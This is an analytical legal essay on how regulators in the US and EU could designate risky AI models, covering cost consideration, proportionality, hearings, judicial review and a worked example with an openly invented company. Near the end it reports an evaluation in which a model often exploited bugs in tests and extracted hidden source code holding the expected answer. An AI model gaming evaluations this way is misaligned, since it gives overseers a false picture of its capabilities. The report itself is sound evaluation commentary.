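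The Clean Air Act told the EPA to regulate hazardous pollutants from power plants, such as mercury, if it found regulation "appropriate and necessary". The EPA made that finding and said cost was irrelevant to it. *The Supreme Court Holds Unlawful EPA's Mercury and Air Toxics Standards*, a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring, puts the cost to industry at about $9.6 billion a year and the direct benefit of cutting mercury at $4 million to $6 million. But the same controls also reduce soot and sulphur dioxide, and *Environmental Law Leading Case*, a comment in the Harvard Law Review, notes that these side benefits brought the total benefit to between $37 billion and $90 billion a year.

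The EPA therefore had an analysis showing that the rule was well worth its cost, but it lost because it did not rely on that analysis when it adopted the rule, as the legal news site JD Supra explains. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), five justices held that an agency told to decide whether regulation is "appropriate" can't ignore cost. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the word naturally includes every relevant factor. He compared the EPA to someone who decides to buy a Ferrari without considering the price because he plans to consider it later, when choosing the sound system.

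Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, thought the EPA could reasonably wait to consider costs. *Michigan et al. v. EPA et al* (2016), a summary on a website about state attorneys general, quotes her as writing that the EPA would consider costs "in every round thereafter" and could not have measured them accurately at the start. Scalia answered that the EPA had called cost irrelevant, not postponed considering it. An agency that designates an AI model before anyone has written the detailed duties should therefore give its best estimate of their cost in the decision and say that it will weigh that cost when it writes them.

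Congress can also bar an agency from considering cost. The EPA sets national limits on common air pollutants at the level "requisite to protect the public health". In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court held unanimously that this wording bars the EPA from considering what the limits cost. Other statutes leave the choice to the agency. In *Entergy v. Riverkeeper* (2009), the Court let the EPA weigh costs against benefits when it set standards for power plants' water intakes, which kill fish, although the statute called for the "best technology available" and did not mention costs.

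Most wording for an AI statute would fall somewhere between *Whitman* and *Michigan*. Suppose Congress said that an agency "may" designate any model whose capabilities "could materially contribute to mass casualties". The agency would argue that *Whitman* applies, because the test concerns only danger. The developer would answer that "may" gives the agency a choice, and that no sensible official would make it without considering the consequences. The older D.C. Circuit cases favour the agency, since they do not require a cost-benefit analysis unless Congress does. In a footnote to the MetLife ruling, Collyer doubted that those cases survive *Michigan*, but no higher court has adopted her view. Congress could settle the matter by stating in the statute whether the agency must consider cost.

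### From "appropriate" to "risk-related"

FSOC lost on the issue of cost because Judge Collyer applied *Michigan* to the Dodd-Frank Act. Both steps of her reasoning are open to question.

Her first step relied on the word "appropriate", which the two statutes use differently. Congress told the EPA to decide whether *regulation* was appropriate. It told FSOC to consider ten listed factors and any other risk-related *factors* that FSOC "deems appropriate", which on a natural reading lets FSOC choose what else to consider. The campaign group Better Markets (2016) made this point in a brief supporting FSOC's appeal, arguing that FSOC had never deemed cost an appropriate factor and that the courts should defer to that choice. Part of the argument relied on Chevron deference, which *Loper Bright* ended, but "deems" is the kind of word that still leaves a decision to the agency.

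Her second step, as the law firm Paul, Weiss summarises it, was to count cost as a risk because it might make MetLife more vulnerable to distress. This is persuasive, but only for costs that weaken the company. MetLife also argued that it would have to raise prices and leave some markets, which would harm consumers without necessarily making MetLife more likely to fail. The judge nevertheless concluded that FSOC could not know whether the designation "does significantly more harm than good", which is a much wider question. The law firm Dechert's *MetLife Opinion Turns the Tables on FSOC* presents that conclusion as obvious, and it may be as policy, but it doesn't follow from a duty to consider risk-related factors.

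The narrower version of her argument would be useful to an AI developer under almost any statute. If designation made a dangerous event more likely, for example by pushing users towards a less careful competitor, an agency charged with preventing that event would have to consider this. Even *Whitman* doesn't rule out this argument. Earlier in the same litigation, the D.C. Circuit had held that the EPA must consider evidence that ground-level ozone protects people from ultraviolet radiation. So a statute that bars an agency from considering monetary cost does not necessarily let it ignore the possibility that its own measure is dangerous.

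### How much analysis a US court expects

Considering costs is less demanding than a formal cost-benefit analysis, in which an agency puts a monetary value on each advantage and disadvantage and compares the totals. To consider costs, an agency need only identify the main ones, judge their size, and explain why the action is still worthwhile. In *Michigan*, the Court required only this and let the EPA decide how to do it.

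The EPA took the lighter approach in its 2016 response. It found that the $9.6 billion cost was about 3% of the power industry's annual sales and considered the likely effect on electricity prices. It concluded that the industry could absorb the cost and that the reduction in toxic pollution justified it. It offered the formal analysis only as a second, separate ground. The EPA withdrew this finding in 2020, when it gave little weight to the side benefits, and reinstated it in 2023. The Supreme Court had not decided whether side benefits count. An AI agency could face the same dispute if it counted as a benefit the ordinary crimes that better security at a developer would prevent.

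Courts expect more from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), because Congress requires it to consider the effects of its rules on "efficiency, competition, and capital formation". In 2010 the SEC adopted a rule that let shareholders who had held at least 3% of a company for three years put their own candidates for director on the company's ballot papers. In *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011), the D.C. Circuit struck it down. The SEC had received figures from earlier contests but did not estimate how much companies would spend opposing these candidates. It suggested, without evidence, that boards might decide not to oppose them. The court also found that the SEC had framed costs and benefits "inconsistently and opportunistically".

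The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, went further in *Chamber of Commerce v. SEC* (2023). The SEC had required companies to disclose more about purchases of their own shares, and said it could not quantify most of the economic effects. Business groups had suggested ways to do so, but the SEC had not properly considered them. The court gave the SEC 30 days to correct the problem and vacated the rule when the SEC missed the deadline.

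Both rulings depend on the SEC's own statutes and concern general rules, not decisions about one company. The executive orders that require cost-benefit analysis also apply to rules, and companies can't enforce them in court. Still, a developer would cite the SEC cases if a designation statute mentioned competition or innovation, and a developer based in Texas could sue in a court bound by *Chamber of Commerce*.

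The agency's best answer would be *Investment Company Institute v. CFTC* (2013), though Judge Collyer doubted the case's future. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission had required some investment funds to register and report data, and the funds complained that it had put no figure on the benefit of preventing a future financial crisis. The D.C. Circuit replied that the law "does not require agencies to measure the immeasurable". The statute in that case required the commission to consider costs and benefits, so the decision is good authority that an agency can meet such a requirement without putting a dollar figure on a catastrophe. It doesn't excuse an agency from estimating what it can measure, such as the salaries of the staff who would run the required tests.

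### Proportionality and impact assessment in the EU

EU law has no equivalent of the argument over "appropriate", because every EU measure must be proportionate. It must be capable of achieving its aim and go no further than necessary, so the authority must choose the less burdensome of two equally effective measures. The measure's disadvantages must also not be excessive compared with its aim. When an authority has wide discretion, the courts annul a measure only if it is "manifestly inappropriate". In *Pfizer*, the General Court described cost-benefit analysis as one expression of proportionality in decisions about risk, and accepted that protecting health can justify heavy losses for particular companies.

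In a 2000 communication, the Commission also committed to comparing the likely consequences of acting and of not acting when it considers measures based on the precautionary principle. The comparison would include an economic analysis where appropriate and possible. The General Court applied this commitment in both of its 2018 rulings on insecticides.

*BASF Agro* (T-584/13) concerned the Commission's restriction of fipronil to greenhouse crops and to the seeds of a few vegetables, such as leeks and onions, that farmers harvest before they flower. According to the General Court of the European Union's *The General Court confirms the validity of the restrictions* (2018), a press release on both judgments, the Commission had not compared the consequences of these limits with those of doing nothing. The court annulled the limits for that reason, without finding that fipronil was safe for bees,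 and held that the omission breached the precautionary principle itself.

Bayer and Syngenta made the same complaint about the limits on neonicotinoids, but the Commission could show that it had considered the consequences. Its main evidence was an internal note to the responsible commissioner. The note recorded that campaigners wanted a total ban, and an annex summarised a study that the companies had commissioned on jobs, the economy and the environment. The General Court of the European Union held that the Commission need only have "acquainted itself with the effects, positive and negative, economic and otherwise", and taken them into account. It did not need to write a formal report, or make precise estimates where these would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. The judges reasoned that the Commission would have no need for precaution if it could know all the consequences of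 acting and not acting.

The court even let the Commission rely on the absence of reported harm. Germany, France, Italy and Slovenia had already suspended some uses of these insecticides, and in several meetings with the Commission none had reported that this harmed farming or the environment. Syngenta objected that "if one does not look one will not find". The objection has some force, but the Commission had at least asked the countries with relevant experience for their views on the restrictions. For an AI designation, the closest equivalent to those countries would be the providers of models above 10^25 FLOP, which have had safety duties since August 2025. The Commission could ask them what those duties have cost.

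The Commission would take a risk by doing only the minimum that the court accepted in *Bayer*. Bozzini and Stokes (2018), in *Court Upholds Restrictions on Neonicotinoids*, point out that the Commission's 2017 handbook on policymaking appears to require a formal impact assessment for every act based on precaution, which is stricter than the court's reading. A provider could argue that the handbook is a rule of conduct that limits the Commission's discretion. The argument might fail, since the handbook is advice to staff, but a short written assessment would remove the basis for it.

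To satisfy proportionality, the Commission must also address less burdensome alternatives. Bayer and Syngenta proposed better labels and deflectors on sowing machines to keep dust away from bees. The Commission replied that it could not be sure users would follow labels, and that the food safety authority could not quantify how well deflectors worked. Bayer had claimed that about 80% of people read pesticide labels always or most of the time. The survey it relied on gave 66%, with the rest reading them only sometimes or never, so the court accepted that amateur gardeners were likely to misuse the products. An AI provider might propose voluntary testing, or terms of use that forbid dangerous requests, as an alternative to designation. The Commission could lawfully reject these proposals if it explained why it could not verify the testing, or why criminals would ignore the terms.

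The EU legislature has more latitude than the Commission to act without an impact assessment. After the terrorist attacks in Paris in November 2015, the Commission proposed stricter firearms rules without one, and the Czech Republic challenged the resulting directive partly on that ground. In *Czech Republic v Parliament and Council* (C-482/17, 2019), the Court of Justice held that a missing assessment does not automatically make a law invalid. The legislature may go without one when the particular situation calls for it, as long as it has enough other information to judge proportionality. Here it had an earlier evaluation of the old rules and several studies. The ruling would help to defend an urgent amendment to the AI Act, but the Commission's designation of a single model is closer to *BASF Agro*.

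It is uncertain how far a provider could use proportionality to contest classification under the AI Act. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is classified automatically, so the Commission makes no choice that a court could call disproportionate. The provider would have to argue that the Act itself is disproportionate, which *Amazon* makes difficult. Under Article 52(4) the Commission "may" designate a model, so proportionality should apply to that decision. But the Commission would argue that the legislature chose the duties and their cost, and would cite Apple's failed attempt to challenge its duties as a gatekeeper by contesting its designation.

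The Commission's defence could weaken that argument. If it relied on the precautionary principle to designate a model on incomplete evidence, it would have to compare the consequences of acting and not acting, a duty it failed to meet in *BASF Agro*. The provider, though designated on a lower standard of proof, could then demand to see that comparison.

### What to count for an AI model

Designation causes only the costs that would not have arisen without it. Many frontier developers already test their models for dangerous capabilities and protect them from theft, so designating one of them may cost little. It may also achieve little, unless the developer would otherwise have cut back on this work. An authority that counts all of a developer's safety work as a benefit of designation can't leave the same work out of the costs. The SEC lost a court case in 2011 over this kind of inconsistency.

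| Cost | How well an authority can measure it |
|---|---|
| Compliance spending: tests, security, reports, staff | Fairly well, from the developer's budget and from providers that already have the same duties |
| Delayed release | Partly. The developer can forecast lost revenue, but has a reason to overstate it |
| Lost benefits to users, including legitimate researchers whose requests a model refuses | Poorly. Refusal rates are measurable, but the value of the missing answers mostly isn't |
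| Effects on developers that publish their models' weights | Poorly in money, though the authority can describe which duties they can't meet |
| Cost of not designating | The size of a past disaster gives some guide to the harm, but its probability is largely unknown |

The published estimates for the AI Act are a poor basis for the first row. *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), by Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and cut investment in AI by almost 20%. The centre belongs to a Washington think tank whose donors include large technology companies. *Clarifying the Costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), a reply by Moritz Laurer, Andrea Renda and Timothy Yeung, argued that the figure was far too high, mainly because only a small share of AI systems would count as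 high-risk. Renda also had an interest, because he had led the study for the Commission from which Mueller took his cost figures.

Laurer and his co-authors seem to have made the stronger argument, but the dispute doesn't help much with designation because both sides were estimating the cost of rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no duties for general-purpose models. An authority would do better to ask the developer what it spends on each duty and compare the total with the cost of building the model. In its published answers, the Commission estimates that training a model with 10^25 FLOP costs tens of millions of euros. A €2 million testing programme would add modestly to that cost, but could be a serious burden on a university group that had adapted somebody else's model.

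Developers that publish their models' weights need separate treatment, because anyone can download such a model, alter it and run it privately. The developer can't watch for misuse or withdraw the model. Its only way to comply with a duty to reduce risks might be not to publish, and much of the harm would then fall on the researchers and small companies that rely on free models. The AI Act exempts many open-source models from some duties, but not those with systemic risk. Failing to designate an open model is also riskier, because a mistaken release is permanent. An authority should discuss both effects, and a developer could fairly complain if the authority mentioned only the risk of not designating.

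### Catastrophic risk and break-even analysis

Some supporters of strict regulation reply that cost-benefit analysis can't handle catastrophes. One problem is that nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely an AI disaster is. The economist Martin Weitzman described a deeper problem in a 2009 paper on climate change. Expected loss is the probability of each outcome multiplied by its size, added up over all outcomes. Suppose that every time a disaster becomes ten times larger, it becomes only five times less likely. Each larger class of disaster then adds twice as much to the total as the one before, so the sum grows without limit, and the estimate depends almost entirely on the worst disaster the analyst includes.

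This is a good reason to distrust a single figure for expected loss, but it doesn't show that an authority can ignore cost. A developer could use the same argument in reverse by imagining that its model would have helped to stop a pandemic and claiming that the loss from any delay is unlimited too.

A court could accept break-even analysis instead of an estimate of the disaster's probability. The authority would calculate how much designation must reduce that probability to cover its cost, then explain why a reduction of that size is plausible. If designation costs *C* a year and the disaster would cause harm *H*, designation breaks even when it lowers the yearly probability by *C*/*H*. If it would remove only a fraction *r* of the risk, the yearly probability beforehand must be at least *C*/(*rH*) for designation to break even.

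American agencies already use this method. The White House budget office recommended it in 2003 for rules with important benefits that agencies can't quantify. The Transportation Security Administration applied it to its 2016 rule on airport body scanners, calculating how often the scanners would have to prevent an attack to justify their cost. The method suits judicial review because each side can dispute the inputs separately. The developer knows *C* better than the authority does. The authority can take *H* from a documented event, such as a past epidemic or a major cyberattack, and repeat the calculation for a smaller and a larger one. It should not start with human extinction, because *H* would then be so large that any designation would pass.

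An authority that uses break-even analysis must still defend its judgment that designation would reduce risk enough to justify the costs. If the required reduction is one in a million a year, disagreement about the true probability may hardly matter. If it is one in twenty, the authority needs strong evidence that the danger is that great. The method also can't replace a finding that Congress requires, such as the finding of significant risk demanded in the Benzene case. But it goes beyond what the General Court required of the Commission in *Bayer*, and it resembles the ranges that FSOC proposed in 2026 for benefits it can't estimate exactly.

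The fraction *r* is likely to be the hardest figure for the authority to defend. Designating one model prevents little harm if an attacker can get the same help from three undesignated ones. The developer will know which models those are, and will ask the authority to show that designation would reduce misuse, not just move it elsewhere. The authority could answer that it is designating the others as well, or that its tests found a capability the others lack. If it can do neither, *r* may be close to zero, and even a low-cost designation would be hard to justify on this method.

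## Hearing the developer, giving reasons and defending the decision in court

A developer usually knows more than the authority about how its model works, what designation would cost and which rival models could do the same harm. If the authority hears the developer before deciding, it can correct mistakes that would otherwise come up in court. EU law gives companies a general right to such a hearing. In the United States, the right depends on the statute and on what the company stands to lose.

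### The right to be heard in the EU

The leading case is *Technische Universität München* (C-269/90, 1991), in which the Court of Justice declared invalid the Commission's refusal to exempt an electron microscope from customs duty. The Technical University of Munich had imported the microscope from Japan, and EU rules allowed the exemption if no European company made an equivalent instrument. The Commission refused after a group of experts advised that a European microscope would do. The Court found that the university had never had a chance to put its case to the experts, that nothing showed the experts knew the relevant scientific fields, and that the Commission had given inadequate reasons.

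The Court reasoned that procedure matters more when an authority has wide discretion over a technical question. The authority must examine "carefully and impartially all the relevant aspects of the individual case", let the company make its views known, and give adequate reasons. A provider could cite the ruling to challenge a designation in which computer scientists had judged a model's skill in virology.

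Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights now guarantees similar rights. EU institutions must hear a company before taking an individual measure that would adversely affect it, let it see its file (subject to legitimate confidentiality), and give reasons. If a company was not heard, the court annuls the decision only if a hearing might have changed the outcome, which is easy to argue when the decision rests on a disputed test.

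### No written procedure for designations

The Commission has detailed rules for some proceedings under the AI Act, but not for designations. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) covers only model evaluations and fines. It took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. A provider facing a fine can see the Commission's file and has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, in up to 50 pages plus annexes.

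Article 52, as published by the European Commission, does not include a hearing. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) promises a provider whose rebuttal it intends to reject a draft of the decision, access to the file and a reasoned answer. For a designation under Article 52(4), the guidelines describe only the request for reassessment, which the provider can make no earlier than six months after the decision. A provider whose model the Commission designates on its own initiative seems to need these protections more, because it may have had no chance to make its case, while a provider that filed a rebuttal has already done so once.

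Article 94 of the Act probably fills part of the gap. It gives providers of general-purpose models the rights in Article 18 of *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (European Parliament and Council, 2019), an EU law on product inspections (text reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*). Under Article 18, an authority must give the company at least 10 working days to comment before it decides. It must then state the exact grounds for its decision and tell the company how and by when it can challenge it. If the matter is too urgent to allow time for comments, the authority must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the decision.

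The wording of Article 94 does not limit it to enforcement, though the Commission could argue that it applies only there, because it sits in the Act's enforcement chapter and recital 164 describes it as a safeguard in investigations. The Charter applies in any case. The Commission would be safest if it sent the provider a draft designation with the evidence and allowed 21 days to respond, as it does for fines.

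The draft decision should describe the tests in detail. During an evaluation, the Commission may require a provider to switch off any logging that would record the Commission's access to the model. This protects the test, but the provider may then not know what the Commission asked the model to do. To let the provider check the result, the Commission would have to disclose the model version, the tools, the number of attempts and a fair sample of the tasks.

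The Commission can also order urgent interim measures without designating a model, including keeping it off the market. The implementing regulation allows this if there is a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act. But the Act places fewer duties on providers whose models are not classed as systemic risks, so the Commission might have to designate a model before it could find an apparent breach.

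### Evidence the developer cannot see

Some evidence is too sensitive to give to the provider. Test questions about pathogens could help an attacker, and a comparison with the most advanced models may reveal rivals' trade secrets. In proceedings over fines, the Commission can show unredacted documents to named outside lawyers and technical experts, who may not pass them on to the provider. It could do the same for designations. The regulation excludes internal documents of the Commission and the scientific panel from access, but the Commission would be unwise to withhold a panel alert that it relied on.

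Intelligence reports are harder to handle. In 2001 the EU froze the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whom a United Nations committee had listed as an associate of al-Qaeda. He won in court in 2008 because the EU had not told him the reasons for the freeze. The Commission then sent him a short summary of reasons and listed him again. In *Kadi II* (C-584/10 P, 2013), the Court of Justice held that the new listing was also unlawful, because the Commission had produced no evidence for the allegations he denied.

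The Court allowed the authority to withhold evidence from the company for overriding security reasons, but at least one of the authority's reasons for its decision must be specific and supported by evidence. The authority must still show the withheld evidence to the judges, who decide whether the secrecy is justified and how much weight to give material that the company couldn't answer. If the authority refuses, they decide without that evidence. This could cause difficulty for the Commission, which would probably get its intelligence about AI misuse from member states that might not want a court in Luxembourg to read it.

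American courts accept secret evidence more readily. In *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), the president had ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell wind farm projects near a Navy training area in Oregon. The D.C. Circuit held that due process entitled the company to notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it, but not to the classified evidence. The same court applied similar rules to Hesai in 2026.

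Ralls had property to lose, but a developer that only had to test its model and file reports might struggle to show that it had lost anything the Fifth Amendment protects. The APA requires little procedure when an agency decides an individual case informally, so Congress should write a hearing into the statute, as it did for companies that FSOC proposed to designate.

### Naming the right company

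In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X under the Digital Services Act. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026) summarises the challenge by X.AI Holdings, one of the companies the Commission held liable. The company argues that the Commission never addressed a designation to it or notified it of one, and that EU decisions bind only their addressees. It also disputes the Commission's theory that it forms a single economic entity with Elon Musk and two other X companies. Its other complaints include that the Commission relied on undisclosed evidence and fined it for a period before it existed. The General Court does not appear to have ruled yet.

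AI developers could raise the same objection, since one company in a group may train a model and another may sell it in Europe. A provider outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU, and if the Commission notified only the representative, the provider could argue that it was not bound. The Commission should name every company it considers a provider, explain why, and check the list again after a merger.

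### What a developer can challenge, and when

In the EU, a company can seek annulment only of acts that change its legal position. A designation does, but a draft decision or an alert from the scientific panel normally doesn't, because the Commission may still decide not to designate the model.

A provider should also be able to challenge the rejection of its rebuttal in court. The EU courts generally let a company challenge a refusal if the measure it asked for would have had legal effects, and accepting the rebuttal would have ended the duties that come with the systemic-risk class. This should answer the objection, which the Commission might raise, that the rejection changed nothing because the model was already in the class.

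The Commission might also not answer at all. Article 52 sets no deadline for deciding on a rebuttal, and the provider's duties continue in the meantime. Under Article 265 TFEU, the provider can formally call on the Commission to act and sue if it has not taken a position within two months.

An annulment action must be brought within two months of notification, plus a standard ten days for distance, and the courts apply this limit strictly. X.AI Holdings sued on 16 February 2026. If the Commission notified the company on 5 December, the date of the decision, that was the last possible day, since the period would have ended on a Sunday and was therefore extended to Monday.

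A provider can also challenge the rules on which a decision is based. If the Commission had changed the computation threshold by delegated act, a provider challenging the rejection of its rebuttal could use Article 277 TFEU to argue that the act was unlawful, even after the deadline for challenging the act directly had passed. If the court agreed, it would disregard the act in that case but not annul it. Waiting is risky for a provider that could clearly have challenged the act directly, because the courts have sometimes refused to hear the argument later.

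Article 277 could also help a provider challenge guidelines. Under its guidelines, the Commission will check whether a provider's arguments are "manifestly calling into question" the presumption of high-impact capabilities. That wording comes from the Digital Markets Act, not from Article 52. A provider that lost under this standard could argue that the Commission had used guidelines to make the legal test harder to meet.

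In the United States, under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), a company can challenge an agency's action as final under the APA only if the agency has finished making its decision and the decision has legal consequences. A label that triggers no duties would probably fail the second condition. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's social media post about Anthropic as final action, although his staff had not yet written the supporting memo. An official can therefore expose an agency to a lawsuit by announcing a designation before the analysis is complete. The court ruled for agencies that had taken only interim measures against the company.

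The general US time limit is six years, but statutes often set a shorter one. MetLife had 30 days to challenge its designation, and Anthropic had 60 days under the procurement law behind its D.C. Circuit case. Anthropic filed both of its lawsuits on 9 March 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). Anthropic (2026) said in its brief that it did not receive a formal determination dated 3 March until 19 March, ten days after it sued. If Congress sets a short deadline, it should start on the day the developer receives the full reasons.

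### Suspending a designation during the case

An EU judge can suspend a decision if the company has an arguable case, would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm before the judgment, and is favoured by the balance of interests. Financial loss rarely counts as irreparable. ByteDance asked the General Court to suspend its gatekeeper designation, arguing that it would otherwise have to disclose sensitive information about how TikTok profiles its users. The court's president refused in February 2024, finding that ByteDance had not shown a real risk of disclosure.

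Amazon initially did better by challenging a single duty. In September 2023 the president suspended the company's obligation to publish a searchable archive of the advertisements on its site. The vice-president of the Court of Justice reversed the suspension in March 2024. He accepted that Amazon was likely to suffer serious and irreparable harm, but gave more weight to the public interest in applying the Digital Services Act without years of delay.

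An AI provider would probably also do best to ask the court to suspend a single duty, such as handing over sensitive details of its security, because a court can't undo a disclosure, whereas a test only costs money. The provider would still have to overcome the reasoning in Amazon's case, and preventing mass casualties is a stronger public interest than transparency about advertising.

US judges consider similar factors when deciding whether to pause an agency's decision: the company's likelihood of winning, irreparable harm, harm to others, and the public interest. Within two weeks, Anthropic won an injunction in California and failed to get a stay from the D.C. Circuit. The D.C. Circuit agreed that the case needed a speedy decision, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). A fast schedule may be the most valuable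 order that a developer with a short-lived product can realistically get.

Government lawyers can also reduce the harm by narrowing a designation in court. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a post on the law firm Wiley's site, lists what they conceded in California, including that military contractors could still use Claude on other work and could even use it, under a general licence, to write software for a national security system. Judge Rita Lin granted the injunction anyway. Such concessions make a designation easier to defend, but an agency can get the same benefit, and spare customers weeks of uncertainty, by writing the limits into its decision.

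### What winning achieves

An EU court that annuls a designation normally treats it as though it had never existed, so a fine for breaching the resulting duties would lose its basis. Article 264 TFEU lets the court keep the effects temporarily, as the General Court did with the decisions setting Meta's and TikTok's fees. In 2008 the Court of Justice kept the freeze on Kadi's assets for up to three months so that he could not move the money while the EU corrected its procedure. The Commission could ask the court to keep a designation's effects in the same way if a model's security might otherwise lapse.

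After a court annuls a decision, the Commission can resume from the step where it went wrong. In June 1994 the Court of Justice annulled fines on a cartel of plastics makers because the Commission had not properly authenticated its decision. The Commission adopted a new decision six weeks later without repeating its investigation, and the Court upheld that approach in 2002. If the Commission designated a model without a hearing, it could probably hold one and decide again, but if its tests were unreliable, it would need new ones.

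US courts usually set an unlawful decision aside, but they can also return it to the agency while leaving it in force, which is called remand without vacatur. In *Allied-Signal v. NRC* (1993), the D.C. Circuit said the choice depends on how serious the error is and how much disruption cancelling the decision would cause. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had failed to explain why it exempted universities but not a uranium processor from its annual fees. The court left the fees in place because the agency might well be able to justify them, and refunds would have been disruptive.

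Sending a designation back to the agency for correction while leaving it in force would help an agency that had overlooked one study but had good evidence that the developer's security was inadequate, though it should not help an agency that lacked legal power to make the designation. This remedy was not available to FSOC in the MetLife case, because the Dodd-Frank Act told the judge either to dismiss the case or to rescind the designation. Congress could give courts more choice in an AI statute.

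When a court sends a decision back, the agency can explain its original reasons more fully or make a new decision. In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents* (2020), the Supreme Court refused to let an agency defend its old decision with new reasons. An agency that wants to rely on new test results should therefore issue a new designation and let the developer respond to the results.

### When the model is gone before the judgment

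MetLife waited about 14 months for its ruling, and Zalando about 26. ByteDance's gatekeeper case took eight months because the General Court used its expedited procedure. Anthropic's D.C. Circuit case took a little over six months. Leading AI developers often replace their best models within months, and sometimes within weeks. By the time Lin ruled in August, the government was already discussing Anthropic's newer Mythos model with the company.

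EU courts rule on a company's challenge only if the company still has something to gain from the ruling. If a provider had withdrawn its model from the market, the Commission could ask the court to close the case. The provider could answer that it still faced a fine for the earlier period, or that the Commission would probably repeat the error with the provider's next model. Past duties also remain in place if the Commission ends a designation only for the future. The General Court ruled on the Facebook Marketplace designation after the Commission had withdrawn it.

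US courts dismiss a case as moot if it no longer affects the parties. One exception covers disputes that end too quickly for a court to decide them but are likely to recur between the same parties. The D.C. Circuit generally considers less than two years too short, so disputes over most frontier models would meet the first condition. The developer would still have to show that its next model would probably face the same legal dispute, which is easier if it is contesting the agency's method rather than one test result.

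The other exception stops a defendant from escaping judgment by ending the conduct being challenged. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government had removed a man from its No Fly List and declared that it would not relist him based on the information it then had. The Supreme Court unanimously let his case continue, because these steps did not show that the government wouldn't list him again for the same kind of conduct. An agency that withdrew a designation shortly before a hearing would face the same difficulty unless it also renounced its reasons for the designation.

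Compensation is unlikely in either the US or the EU. The APA does not provide for money damages, and the EU pays only for a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that protects the company. A provider that wins two years after the designation may get little beyond a precedent.

### Designating a model, a family or a developer

How long a case stays relevant also depends on what the authority designates. If it designates a single version of a model, the authority's test results closely match the designation, but the developer can make the decision obsolete by updating the model.

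In the EU, a designation should continue through later updates, because the Commission counts versions from the same large pre-training run as one model. It ends when the next large run starts a new model. If another company modifies the model, the Commission generally treats the result as a new model with a new provider only when the modification used more than a third of the original training computation.

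The drawback is that the evidence goes out of date. A provider might retrain a model so much that the test results behind the designation no longer applied, yet have to wait six months before requesting reassessment. The Commission could reduce the problem by stating in the decision which capabilities led to the designation and offering to retest the model if they change substantially.

A designation lasts longest when it applies to the developer. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic as a supplier, so the release of a new model did not end either lawsuit. FSOC also designated companies. But an authority would need a reason to think that the developer itself presented the risk, and a developer with one dangerous model and ten harmless ones could object to duties on the harmless ones. The AI Act does not allow this approach because it classifies models.

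Congress could combine the two by having an agency designate a developer once one of its models had a listed dangerous capability. The duties would then cover that model and any later one that matched it on the same tests. Retiring the first model would not end a lawsuit over the designation, and the developer could still dispute whether a particular later model was covered.

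## A draft designation worked through

The steps are easier to judge in one complete example. The model, the company, the American statute and the figures in the draft paragraphs are invented, but the measurements and incidents that the authority weighs first are real.

Marlock, a company in Rotterdam, trained a general-purpose model called Marlock 2 with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 60% of the EU presumption threshold. It published the weights on 1 September 2026. It also sells access through its own servers, where 14,000 businesses in the Union have registered. In March 2027 it plans to publish an improved version built from the same pre-training run. Security researchers have reported that Marlock 2 is unusually good at breaking into computer networks, and the Commission is considering a designation under Article 52(4).

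In the American version, the Secretary of Commerce acts under a statute that copies the wording of section 113 of the Dodd-Frank Act:

> The Secretary may designate a general-purpose AI model if the Secretary determines that misuse of the model, or the nature, scope, scale or mix of its capabilities, could pose a threat to critical infrastructure in the United States. The Secretary shall consider the model's measured capabilities, its availability, the safeguards on its use, and any other risk-related factors that the Secretary deems appropriate.

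Like FSOC, the Secretary has two possible grounds. The misuse ground requires a chain of events from an attacker to the damage. The other ground suits evidence about the model itself. The Secretary should decide early which ground to use, because each needs different evidence.

### What the real evidence can support

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is the best-known record of what AI models can do on their own. METR, an American non-profit, gives each model more than a hundred software tasks and estimates how long each task takes human experts. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in expert time, at which it is predicted to succeed half the time.

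These figures have wide margins of error, and METR's David Rein calls the measurement "extremely noisy" in Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. METR's interval for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which uses METR's data file as it stood in October 2026, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a central estimate of 12 hours and an interval of about 5 to 61 hours. At an 80% success rate, the same model's horizon falls to about 70 minutes.

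How testers score cheating can matter even more. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often exploited bugs in METR's tests or used methods that the tasks ruled out. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated a horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if testers discard those attempts, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. It considered none of these figures robust. An authority that quoted only the largest figure would mislead the court, but quoting only the smallest would omit evidence relevant to a cyber designation, because extracting a hidden answer resembles hacking.

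OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but also tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Comparing models tested on different tasks is risky. When METR changed its tasks in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% (METR 2026). An official who compared Marlock 2's score on the new tasks with a rival's score on the old ones could find that the two models matched only because the tasks differed.

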